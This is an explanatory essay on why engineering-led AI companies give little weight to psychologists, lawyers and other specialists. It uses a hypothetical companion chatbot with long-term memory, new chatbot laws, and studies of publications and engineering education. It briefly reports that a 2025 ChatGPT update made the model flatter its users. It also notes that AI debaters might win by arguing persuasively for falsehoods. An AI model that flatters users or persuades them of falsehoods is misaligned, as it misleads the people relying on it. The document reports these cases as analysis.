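# Why technology firms underweight expertise from other disciplines, and what academic interdisciplinary review offers AI product development

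## What the criticism claims and how it could be tested

In many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products, engineers and product managers set the goals, take responsibility for the product and decide when to release it. Critics say that these engineering-led firms give too little weight to what psychologists, doctors, lawyers, teachers and social scientists know, and that this harms people. These specialists have domain expertise, which is trained knowledge of the field in which people use a product rather than of how to build it. For a chatbot, domain expertise includes a psychiatrist's knowledge of delusions and, if the chatbot is used in schools, a teacher's knowledge of how children learn.

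Some proposed remedies come from universities, where researchers must satisfy reviewers before they can go ahead. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it, or a grant proposal before a funder pays for it. An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. A psychologist at an American university would normally need an IRB's approval to study whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, but a company normally wouldn't need it to give the same chatbot to millions of customers.

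### A chatbot that remembers

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, an app that people talk to more for companionship than for help with tasks. The app uses a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next and then usually adjust using people's ratings of its answers. By itself, the model retains nothing between conversations. The product team wants to add long-term memory so the app can store what users tell it (a sister's name, a bad week at work, a diagnosis) and use it when they return.

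An engineer will ask whether the app retrieves the right facts, what the storage costs, how much memory slows the replies, and whether users like the result. Companies usually answer the last question with an A/B test. The company gives memory to a random selection of users, leaves the others with the old version, and compares how often the two groups return, how long they stay and how they rate the app. Because users were assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to memory. This is a strong method, but it covers only the outcomes the company chose to measure, during the weeks it measured them.

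A clinical psychologist would want to know how the feature affects a depressed or isolated user over a year. *The missing discipline in AI* (Sacher, Michie and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems which adapt to a person may reinforce that person's beliefs and vulnerabilities, and can increase dependence over time. The usual measures, such as accuracy and user satisfaction, rarely pick up over-reliance, lost confidence or rising anxiety. In the A/B test, a man who opens the app every night because he has stopped seeing his friends counts the same as a man who opens it because he enjoys it. The psychologist might also see a use for memory that the engineer had not considered. If a user talked about suicide last week, an app that remembers this can respond more carefully this week.

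A lawyer would start with definitions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so adding memory to an app that already did the other two would bring it within the definition. The operator would then have to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts, and regularly tell users that they are not talking to a human, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

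The rules are even stricter for users under eighteen. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists a dozen "unsafe" features. One is the use of information about a user's health or personal matters that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that the governor has signed the bill, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a law signed by California's governor in September requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everybody. So the lawyer would have to tell the product team that it cannot offer the feature as designed to teenagers in New York, and that it needs a reliable way to identify teenagers.

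The specialists can also disagree. The New York clause contains no exception for safety, so on its face it would stop the app from using a fourteen-year-old's earlier talk of suicide, which the psychologist might want the app to remember. A company that takes both specialists seriously still has to decide what the app should do.

### Who makes the claim

Two publications from 2019 argue that AI developers need other disciplines, but they ask for different things. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written at OpenAI, makes an argument about the engineering itself. One way to get an AI system to do what people want is to ask people many times which of two outcomes is better, train a model to predict their answers, and then optimise the system to score well on that model. If people answered reliably, only machine-learning problems would remain. But people have biases,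 their answers depend on how the question is worded, and they often lack the knowledge to answer at all. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may require knowledge of both medicine and law.

Irving and Askell looked most closely at debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. A good judge could reach answers this way that he would never have found alone. But if the judge accepts whatever confirms his prejudices, the winning strategy might be to argue convincingly for something false. Irving and Askell proposed to study which of these happens with real people by having people play the parts of the AI systems. They thought most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run such experiments. OpenAI was recruiting people who had it, and Irving and Askell's announcement of the paper invited social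 scientists to apply for full-time jobs.

Sloane and Moss published *AI's social sciences deficit* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* later the same year, citing Irving and Askell's paper. They granted that technologists were increasingly turning to social scientists for help with biased or harmful AI, but complained that the technologists took only the quantitative part of social science. They thought it misguided to frame social issues only in terms that someone can measure in a laboratory or a thought experiment, because real life is where AI fails people. A firm could employ dozens of experimental psychologists, as Irving and Askell recommended, and still have the deficit Sloane and Moss describe.

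More recent versions of the claim are broader and contain little measurement. Sacher and colleagues write that many project teams have no behavioural scientist, or consult one only casually when most of the work is done. Their open letter relies on earlier publications for this and presents no new data, and several signatories work in the field for which they are requesting money. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026), a Swedish group that includes physicists as well as humanities scholars, make a similar complaint in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*. They write that technical projects bring in social scientists late, to manage the ethical implications of choices already made, and that the collaboration is often symbolic. But they are describing how research in general is organised, including its consortia, funders and doctoral programmes. If universities do the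 same thing, the problem is not limited to companies, and academic practice is a less obvious remedy.

### Absent, without influence, or overruled

Critics tend to treat three situations as one, though they call for different remedies. Perhaps nobody with clinical training was involved in the decision on the memory feature. Perhaps the company employed a psychologist, who wrote a memo that nobody in charge of the release had to read. Or perhaps the people in charge read the memo, understood it and released the feature anyway. Hiring would supply missing clinical expertise, but it wouldn't get a psychologist's memos read. If managers understood the warning and overruled it, neither more staff nor better meetings will help unless the managers' reasons change.

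A long-standing objection is that technology firms already employ experts from other disciplines but give them too little power. Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, point out that social scientists have worked on technology products since the late 1970s, when the research laboratory Xerox PARC brought them into product development. More anthropologists joined technology companies in the 1990s, and Microsoft Research, Apple, IBM, Intel, Google and Meta all employ such specialists now. On this view, the specialists are concentrated in ethics and responsible-AI teams outside or beside the product teams, and are "often marginalized within corporations". Recruitment has since widened further. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, reported that a growing number of AI labs were hiring philosophers.

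The objection makes headcounts poor evidence for either side. Companies may still lack some kinds of expertise, because "social scientist" covers many professions. Oduro and Kneese's history is largely about ethnographers and user researchers, whose insights help companies anticipate design needs. A company could have employed anthropologists for forty years and still have no clinician to consult about how a chatbot's memory affects a patient with delusions.

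The standard example of a company overruling specialists comes from social media. Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, report that early user studies inside Facebook and Instagram found that simple design changes could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health, and that the company never adopted the changes at scale because they also lowered advertising revenue. On that account, the company knew the changes could help but preferred the revenue. But overruling a specialist can be right, because delay has drawbacks, memory may help many users, and specialists raise false alarms. Judging that a company was wrong therefore requires a standard for how much weight the warning deserved.

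### What underweighting means

A firm underweights a specialist's judgement when it gives that judgement less influence on a decision than its track record or information value warrants. A firm can give the judgement due weight without following it. The example below, which uses invented figures, makes the definition exact.

A company considers 1,000 new features, of which 5% would do serious harm. A specialist reviews every one before release and flags 60% of the harmful features and 10% of the harmless ones.

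| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 | about 2% |
| All features | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A flag therefore raises the chance of serious harm from 5% to 30/125, or 24%. Suppose that serious harm costs ten times as much as a delay, and that a delay would prevent it. If the delay costs 1 and the chance of harm is *p*, releasing the feature costs 10*p* on average, so the firm should delay whenever *p* is above 10%. If the firm knows only the 5% figure, it should release the feature. Once the specialist has flagged the feature, the firm should delay, so ignoring the flag leads to the wrong decision. Over the thousand features, releasing everything costs 500. Delaying only the flagged ones costs 325, made up of 125 for the delays and 200 for the harmful features that the specialist missed.

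In this example, 95 of the specialist's 125 warnings are wrong. After a year of these warnings, a product manager could truthfully say that about three in four came to nothing, but it would still be a mistake to ignore the next one.

The answer depends on the figures. If the specialist flagged 30% of the harmless features instead of 10%, a flag would raise the chance of harm only to about 9.5%, and the firm would be right to release. If the loss from harm were three times the loss from delay, the threshold would be 33%, and the firm could believe the warning completely and still release. Much of the disagreement between critics and companies is about these quantities and whose losses are counted. A company that leaves out its users' losses may give the specialist's estimate its full weight and still harm them, which is a serious fault that listening better to specialists would not correct.

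### Evidence, and the trouble with hindsight

Underweighting is a pattern in how a firm treats warnings over many decisions, so one bad product cannot establish it. The best evidence would be a complete record of specialists' warnings, dated before each release and including false alarms, along with what the company did and what happened afterwards. The record would support the criticism if flagged features turned out harmful much more often than unflagged ones, yet the company had released both just as readily. It would also need to include the engineers' own forecasts, because a specialist's warning is useful only to the extent that it adds to what the engineers already knew.

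Companies do not normally publish files like that, so researchers must use partial substitutes. Staff lists and publication counts give some evidence of whether the expertise was absent. Fieldwork inside companies can show whether anybody acts on it, and internal documents sometimes show managers overruling it. Controlled tests, in which outside specialists examine a product using a method fixed in advance, can show whether the specialists find faults that the developers missed. The claim would be doubtful if specialists' warnings predicted harm no better than engineers' guesses, or if companies already held back the products that reliable specialists had flagged.

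Most of what the public knows comes from cases in which somebody got hurt, and these cases can easily mislead. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The selection of cases adds to the problem. In the invented example, a firm that released all 1,000 features would release 50 harmful ones, and a journalist who investigated those 50 would find that the firm had ignored warnings about 30 of them. Every warning the journalist found would have been correct, because the 95 false alarms were about harmless features that nobody investigated. A specialist who flagged 60% of all features at random would, on average, also have flagged 30 of the 50 harmful ones, even though those warnings carried no information.

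## Explanations for why engineering-led firms discount other disciplines

If engineering-led firms do underweight specialists from other disciplines, the remedy depends on the reason. The usual explanations are the history of AI research, the appeal of measurement, money, rivalry between professions, and the way engineers are educated. Several could apply to the same company. There is also a respectable case that firms discount these specialists about as much as they should.

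### The bitter lesson

AI researchers have their own reason to doubt experts. For decades, programs built without expert knowledge kept beating programs built with it. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation eventually win by a large margin. In chess, the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He grants that building in human knowledge always helps at first, but says the gains then level off and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress.

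Go is the clearest example. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, first learned from thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how AlphaGo's successor, given only the rules, began with random moves, played against itself for three days, and then beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

In speech recognition, engineers had linguists as colleagues. Frederick Jelinek ran IBM's speech group from 1972, and engineers still repeat his remark from a 1988 workshop: "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) gives a milder account, recalling that IBM's management thought the group would need linguists and lent it three. The group treated recognition as a statistical problem. Given a recorded sound *A*, the program looked for the string of words *W* that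 maximizes P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*), where P(*A*|*W*) is the probability of that sound if somebody said those words and P(*W*) is the probability that anybody would say them.

One of the linguists offered to write "a little grammar" to estimate the second factor, but never did. The group instead predicted each word from the two before it, by counting three-word sequences in a large collection of text. The linguists went back to their old department. Later the group paid Lancaster University for a large set of sentences with the grammar marked, and wanted ordinary native speakers to mark it. But two linguistics professors had guided the Lancaster project from which this work grew, so linguists still helped decide what a correct analysis looked like, even though they no longer had a place in the program.

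Specialists in the field also made a confident mistake. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer rejected the group's paper on statistical translation, saying that researchers had known since 1950 that the approach was wrong. Statistical methods later dominated machine translation. An engineer who knows this story has some reason to be wary when a specialist says something cannot work.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) offers newer evidence for the value of expert knowledge. It covers seventeen data-science challenges drawn from particular industries. One team that attempted all of them found that inputs designed with industry knowledge consistently beat blind automation. This doesn't refute Sutton, who expects expert knowledge to help in the short term.

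To explain why a company ignores its psychologist, however, the argument has to go from "experts do not improve the method" to "nobody needs experts to choose the goal, the measure or the conditions of use". Nothing in the history supports that step. In each of Sutton's examples, people had settled in advance what counted as success. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a speech recogniser either gets a word right or doesn't. More computation raises the score on whatever measure people have picked, including a bad one. If a companion app's developers train it to maximise nightly visits, a more powerful model will be better at bringing users back, including a man who has stopped seeing his friends.

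One can accept the bitter lesson and still see a role for other disciplines. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Sutton and expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold. They propose that AI should aim to quickly learn any task that has "utility", but add that they have not precisely defined utility or said how to determine which tasks matter. A doctor or a teacher might have something to say about what counts as useful and which tasks matter.

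Developers already train models on people's ratings, which contain information that no psychologist has, but somebody still chooses whose ratings to collect and when. A user rates an answer seconds after reading it, and the ratings can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when an update that drew more on user ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users. These problems weaken a reply that a defender of the further step could make, that machines can learn goals from data too and so ratings will perhaps replace the psychologist as self-play replaced the Go masters.

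If this history is the main cause, we would expect AI laboratories to discount specialists more than engineering-led firms do in fields without that history, such as aviation. We would also expect them to discount specialists less when managers choose the goal separately from the method. But Sutton and Jelinek were writing about research, and neither gives an example of a product manager reasoning this way.

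### Measurement

When a product team chooses between versions, an A/B test gives it a number for each one, which a psychologist's memo usually doesn't provide. If the team settles disagreements by comparing numbers, it will overrule the psychologist even when the psychologist is right.

Engineering-led firms have a good reason to prefer numbers. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi et al., 2009) reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve, though the people who proposed them were competent and believed in them. A company with that experience learns to distrust confident forecasts from anyone, including its own engineers. Some AI researchers go further and treat a concept as meaningful only if it can be measured. Goldfeder and colleagues write that a definition nobody can measure is "not really much of a definition at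 all".

Product tests can miss harms that are rare or slow. In a hypothetical companion app, 0.50% of users have a serious mental-health crisis in a given period, and long-term memory raises this to 0.55%. If 10,000 people have the feature and 10,000 don't, the expected result is about 55 crises in one group and 50 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 330,000 people in each group. Releasing the feature to ten million users would cause 5,000 additional crises. Yet the smaller test could easily show that users with memory open the app more often.

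Large companies can run tests on 330,000 people, but they would lack a record of who had a crisis because nobody set out to collect one. This suggests an objection to measurability as the explanation, since psychologists have had questionnaires for depression and loneliness for decades. Measurability can explain why a company favors a number over a vague memo, but not why it doesn't pay for the questionnaire. The reason for that may be financial.

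A measure can also change what people think the goal is. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of software that gives judges a score for how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Preventing further crimes by locking people up is only one of at least seven accepted reasons for punishment, which also include rehabilitation and deterrence. A judge who sees a score related to only one of these reasons may unintentionally give that reason more weight.

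If this explanation is right, influence should depend on the form of the advice. Experimental psychologists should have more influence inside companies than anthropologists with equally good records, which fits Sloane and Moss's complaint that technologists take only the quantitative part of social science. The same warning should also carry more weight once it appears on the team's dashboard.

### Who pays for harm

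The economic explanation applies even if everyone at the company understands what other disciplines offer. A company that releases a product early gets the revenue now, while users bear most of the harm, and any lawsuit comes years later, perhaps after the manager responsible has changed jobs.

In the invented example of the thousand features, releasing a flagged feature cost 2.4 on average and delaying it cost 1. But a company that bears only a third of the harm expects to lose 0.8 by releasing, so it releases even if it fully believes the specialist's warning. It has a financial reason to delay only if it bears more than about 42% of the harm. If losing customers to a rival tripled the cost of delaying, the company would do better to release even if it had to pay for all the harm.

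Davies and colleagues describe a similar race among companies that build products on other firms' AI models. If the developer leaves biases in a model, each company must decide alone whether to correct them, and those that do spend time and money that their competitors save. Employees who object may keep quiet because of their finances or immigration status. Davies and colleagues add that the company behind Facebook and Instagram closed the teams whose user studies had found ways to reduce harm to teenagers.

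But harm does sometimes hurt the company that caused it. Davies and colleagues point out that the teenage mental-health findings damaged social media companies' brands and brought more regulation. They also cite research in financial economics on firms with better records on social responsibility. In one study, these firms had higher stock returns and profits during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and another estimated that they faced 65% lower sanctions from prosecutors. This evidence may be weak, since profitable firms can more easily afford to be responsible, and lighter sanctions may mean only that prosecutors are more lenient with firms that have good reputations.

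If incentives explain why companies discount other disciplines, companies should listen much more to a lawyer who warns of a fine than to a psychologist who warns of dependence, even when both are equally reliable and neither offers a test result. The lawyer is describing a loss to the company, whereas the psychologist is mostly describing a loss to someone else. Companies should also adopt nearly every fix that costs them nothing.

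### Who controls the decision

The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), describes professions as rivals for control over kinds of work. He calls accepted control over a task "jurisdiction". A profession claims jurisdiction by showing that it can diagnose a type of problem, reason about it and treat it, and it presses the claim in law, public opinion and the workplace. New technology starts new disputes by creating tasks that no profession controls yet. Some of these disputes end in a compromise that Abbott calls "advisory jurisdiction", in which one profession may comment on work that another still controls.

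Deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release is a task of this sort. Engineers took it on first because they had built the product, and they understand safety in terms of faults they know how to find and repair. A psychologist who arrives later gets an advisory role. On Abbott's account, the engineers may resist giving the psychologist a larger one, even if the psychologist's advice is good and would cost the company nothing, because by accepting it they would concede that the decision was partly the psychologist's.

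A parallel comes from the sociologist Steve Barley's study, recounted by Selbst and colleagues, of two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians used the scanners in an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results, although the machines were not designed to settle that question.

Abbott's theory fits software less neatly than medicine, because most software jobs in the United States require no licence and many programmers have no engineering degree. In University of Notre Dame's *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students*, the sociologist Erin Cech says that engineering has a monopoly over whole areas of knowledge and that people without the training cannot get in, which is a fair description of the engineers who sign off bridges. Engineers also have an innocent reason to keep control. Somebody has to make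 the final decision, and the people who have to repair a failed release have a better claim to make it than advisers do.

An inexpensive experiment could test this explanation. Researchers could give product teams the same warning and evidence, under a senior engineer's name for some teams and a psychologist's for others. If authority matters, teams should change more decisions when the warning carries the engineer's name.

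### What engineers learn to leave out

The best-known evidence on engineers' education comes from *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), which followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. Students rated how important various things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the first year and the third, the average rating for "understanding how people use machines" fell from 4.28 to 3.55. The rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, and the rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19.

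The third-year students still thought all of this fairly important, but they had moved away from the subject on which a product team might consult a social scientist.

Cech blames the programmes, which students saw as emphasising mathematics and science far more than policy or ethics. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Students who saw less emphasis on social questions did lose more interest in them on the combined scales. But the statistical models explained only about 5% of the variation in how much students changed, and a programme's emphasis did not predict the largest fall, which concerned how people use machines. The study also had no comparison group of history or biology students, so some of the decline may be common among idealistic eighteen-year-olds in general. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical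 Concern*, planned to repeat the survey at five California State University campuses, whose students are much less wealthy and less white.

Perhaps the most public-spirited students leave engineering. In *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, Bielefeldt (2017) found that among 122 students who entered engineering at one university in 2011, 45% of those with the strongest sense of social responsibility later left the subject, compared with 28% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was absent in the group that entered in 2015, although Bielefeldt could follow them for only three semesters. Departures cannot explain Cech's result, because Cech compared the same students over time and included only those who stayed. If both findings hold, companies recruit from a group that has lost some of its most concerned members and whose remaining members have become less concerned.

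Cech blames a set of shared beliefs. She told NSPE, the US society of professional engineers, that "cold-hearted people" were not the cause. One of the beliefs is that engineers can and should keep technical work separate from politics and culture. Another, in Cech's summary of the research, is that "technical" and "social" skills are different and that the social ones are worth less. An engineer who holds these beliefs could care a great deal about users and still think a psychologist's memo has no place in a design review.

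Selbst and colleagues trace a similar habit to the content of the training. Computer science students learn on more or less the first day to treat a system as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs. This is called abstraction, and it is what allows the same code to predict loan defaults in one place and staff turnover in another. Selbst and colleagues, who include computer scientists as well as a sociologist and a lawyer, describe five "traps" into which it leads people who try to build fair systems:

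- **Framing:** they model too little of the system. Software that scores defendants may come with a guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit. But the judge decides who goes to jail, and if judges follow the score only some of the time, the guarantee fails.
- **Portability:** they reuse a tool in a setting with different needs. Even two courts may differ too much to share one.
- **Formalism:** they replace a contested idea such as fairness with a formula. Mathematics cannot choose between formulas that conflict. An employer may not mind interviewing a few unsuitable people, whereas a court should mind very much about jailing somebody who was no danger.
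- **Ripple effects:** they forget that people will behave differently once the tool arrives. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous.
- **Solutionism:** they never ask whether the best answer is to build nothing.

The companion app could fall into most of these. Its team might test the memory feature on the conversation alone and leave out the user's family and doctor, who also affect whether the user gets better. Abstraction also makes software cheap and useful, so no company will give it up. Selbst and colleagues were criticising fairness research, much of it academic, rather than the conduct of firms.

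The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), explains how not knowing a subject leads people to ignore those who do. He defines a trespasser as an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills it requires. Trespassers are confident because they have succeeded in their own field, and they miss their mistakes because they know too little about the other. Ladner, a former hiring manager at a large technology company, makes the charge more bluntly in *What even IS this?*, writing that engineers ask "Does this work?" without stopping to ask "What is this?", and that they typically know nothing of findings that a first-year social science student would recognise.

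Trespassing sometimes succeeds. Jelinek had trained in information theory, yet his group did better at speech recognition than linguists had. The group had an advantage that a product team may not have, because its errors showed up quickly as misrecognised words. A team that misjudges how a chatbot will affect a depressed user over a year gets no such feedback, or learns of its mistake only through legal action. Psychologists also trespass when they predict how a language model will behave.

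If education is the cause, changing it should change behaviour. Cech and two colleagues surveyed more than 500 working engineers. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, by Goldenkoff and Cech, reports that those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted. These results are self-reported, and people who already cared may have chosen the courses. In Michigan Engineering's *Educating people first engineers* (2024), Cech says that only courses within an engineering degree had a robust link to the results, and that training at work did not.

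### The case that firms are right

A defender of current practice can reply that many specialists' records are poor, and that most are unknown.

Managers have some reason to doubt psychological findings. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Given this record, a manager can reasonably ask what evidence supports a psychologist's prediction. But the project did not test clinical or legal knowledge, so it is a poor reason to dismiss a clinician who has treated suicidal patients for twenty years or a lawyer interpreting a statute.

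Specialists also contradict one another, as the psychologist and the lawyer might over what the app should remember about a teenager. Whichever advice the company follows, someone can truthfully say that it ignored an expert's warning. Professions have interests, and Abbott's theory applies to psychologists as much as to engineers. A professional body that calls for expert review of chatbots is also calling for work for its members, though it may still be correct.

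Delay is the most serious part of the defence because it also harms users. If a companion app with a memory would help isolated people, each week of review keeps that help from them. In the invented example, suppose that a delay causes a loss of 1 for the company and 2 for users. Then even a flagged feature should be released, because the average loss from releasing it is 2.4 and the loss from waiting is 3. Reviewers may overlook the harm to users, because people rarely complain about a product they have never seen. Recruitment adds to the delay. Ladner's former employer took an average of 100 days to hire one ethnographer, a researcher who studies how people live by observing them, and a software team may release several versions in that time.

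A newer argument is that engineers can now get much of a specialist's expertise from an AI model. Capable models hold a great deal of textbook knowledge, so a product manager can ask one what would worry a clinical psychologist about a chatbot with a memory and get a decent answer in less than a minute. This lowers the value of a specialist who would only have recited the textbook. But a model is a weaker substitute for someone who has watched patients use these apps, or who would have raised the problem before anybody thought to ask.

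The defence justifies discounting specialists' warnings somewhat, and some specialists' warnings heavily. But how much to discount them should depend on how often they come true. A company that has never checked past warnings against what happened doesn't know whether it discounts them too much, and it cannot justify the discount by citing the specialists' poor record.

### Telling the explanations apart

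The explanations recommend different changes, so a company that tried one of them would learn something about the cause.

| If the main cause is | Specialists should gain influence when the company | They should gain little when it |
|---|---|---|
| the bitter lesson | decides on goals separately from methods | adds them to the team that builds the model |
| measurement | records the outcome that worries them | asks them for more memos |
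| incentives | has to pay for more of the harm | hires more of them |
| authority | gives them a share of the decision | hires more of them as advisers |
| education | teaches engineers the subject, or has them work alongside specialists | faces fines for harms nobody on the team foresees |

Past cases can already rule out some causes. According to Davies and colleagues' account of Facebook and Instagram, the company had its own researchers' results, so neither ignorance nor a lack of measurement explains its decision. Incentives explain it, and authority may have contributed. At IBM, management asked for linguists and the group gave them a chance, but its statistical model worked without them, so the group seems to have given their expertise due weight.

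The spread of capable models has made clinical knowledge almost free to obtain, which provides another test of why engineers ignored it. If they ignored it because it was slow and expensive to get, their decisions should have improved. Ignorance was never the main problem if companies now get the warnings from their own chatbots and release the same features anyway.

New York's law on chatbots for minors will offer a cleaner comparison once it takes effect, because it makes certain harms to teenagers more expensive for companies but doesn't cover adults' versions of the same features. Engineers' education and professional rivalries will be the same for both versions. Companies may respond by consulting only their lawyers, but if they start to consult clinicians about the teenage version and not the adult one, weak incentives explain why they hadn't done so before.

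## Publication counts and fieldwork inside companies

If other disciplines had much influence on AI, AI research papers should show some trace of it. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) looked for that trace in 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, a public website for research papers. They worked out each author's discipline from their earlier publications. An author with at least 90% of their earlier publications in computer science or engineering counted as a computer scientist, and one with a more mixed record received two labels.

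Markus and colleagues then measured how much each paper had to do with society. Two research assistants read 1,002 sentences and marked those that expressed an ethical value, such as privacy, or a concern with a public problem, such as hate speech. The team trained a program on these labels and ran it on as much of each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion as they could extract. The program agreed with the human labels on 94% of the sentences left out of its training.

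Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but nobody from medicine or the natural sciences, devoted an average of 20.9% of their sentences to societal matters, compared with 7.8% for teams made up entirely of computer scientists. The gap remained after adjustment for year, subfield, team size and paper length. But the mixed teams' share of all societal sentences fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the computer scientists' share rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. The remaining quarter, which hardly changed, came from teams that included natural scientists or medical researchers. The decline is therefore in social science and the humanities, and doesn't suggest that doctors are disappearing from AI research.

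Social scientists' share of the papers could fall this far even if none of them left the field. If the field grew twentyfold while they doubled their output, their share would fall by nine-tenths. Markus and colleagues also suggest a benign explanation, that computer scientists have taken up these questions themselves. Computer scientists working without other disciplines produced roughly the same proportion of the papers throughout the decade, but their share of the societal sentences grew, so they wrote more about society relative to everyone else. Conferences and funders may have encouraged this by asking for statements about social impact. The field may also have moved from basic methods towards applications, where social questions come up more often. Or some of these authors may be computational social scientists, who study society with computers and are counted as computer scientists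 because of where they publish.

None of this shows how much the authors know about the social problems they mention. The program counts a passing remark that a new method could detect hate speech the same as a sentence based on years of research on hate speech. It may also overcount, because half of the labelled sentences came from a search for words such as "fairness", so societal sentences were probably much more common in the test than in ordinary papers. If the program wrongly flagged even 5% of ordinary sentences, most of the computer scientists' 7.8% would be mistakes. The paper's overall figure, 26% of sentences, is also hard to reconcile with team averages that run from 7.8% to 20.9%.

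Citations give a longer view. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science from which chatbots came. They summarised the mix of fields in an index:

index = 1 − Σ *p*²

Here *p* is the share of citations that go to a given field, and the sum runs over all 23 fields. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, a decline that most other fields did not share. By 2020, 83% of the citations went to computer science, up from about 54% in 1990. Computer science alone then contributes 0.83², or 0.69, to the sum, so its share largely determines the index.

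Linguistics declined the most. Its share of citations outside computer science fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, and mathematics took up much of the difference. This decline is unsurprising after Jelinek's group and its successors found methods that worked without a grammar, and it may reflect a sound judgement about what linguists could contribute to those methods. Still, in a survey that Wahle and colleagues cite, most respondents wanted natural language processing to draw more on other disciplines, but believed that the field as a whole did not care about this. The citation figures stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Markus and colleagues' figures run two years longer and show the same trend, though they concern authors rather than citations.

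Neither count is good evidence about firms. A psychologist who persuades a product team to drop a feature usually publishes nothing about it, and a sociologist in a company's research lab may publish ten papers without changing a product. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that arXiv omits much of the work companies do.

### What papers mean by an expert

The papers are more useful as evidence of what AI developers ask experts to do. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers that describe building a machine-learning system and refer to experts or non-experts in their titles. Fifty-one of the papers included no criteria for who counted as an expert. Some had exact criteria, such as board certification for dermatologists or more than ten years of maintenance experience for engineers. But in one paper, the "experts in biology" who tested a system were three graduate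 students and an undergraduate.

Experts mostly supplied information. Díaz and Smith counted 37 instances in which experts provided data for training or testing a system, for example by labelling images, and 32 in which they explained or checked facts. They found only four in which experts helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. Only 18 papers involved experts at more than one stage of the work.

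Those four instances matter because choosing the goal is the job Sutton's argument leaves open to other disciplines. A doctor who labels ten thousand scans can make a model more accurate without being asked whether hospitals need it. The sample is limited because it includes some papers from the 1990s and 2000s, and because the search covered only titles, so it missed projects in which experts had a large role that the title did not mention.

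### Ethics teams and product launches

Researchers have to talk to staff or watch them work to learn how much influence specialists have inside companies. Most interviews so far have been with ethics workers, whose job is to find and reduce the social harms of their company's AI products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars on AI ethics.

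Ali and colleagues describe what they found as decoupling, which happens when an organisation adopts a policy or creates an office without changing what it does. The sociologists who developed the idea were thinking of places such as schools, where a principal may announce a new teaching policy but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. In another form, staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the result. Ali and colleagues expected AI ethics to be prone to this second form because its results are hard to measure.

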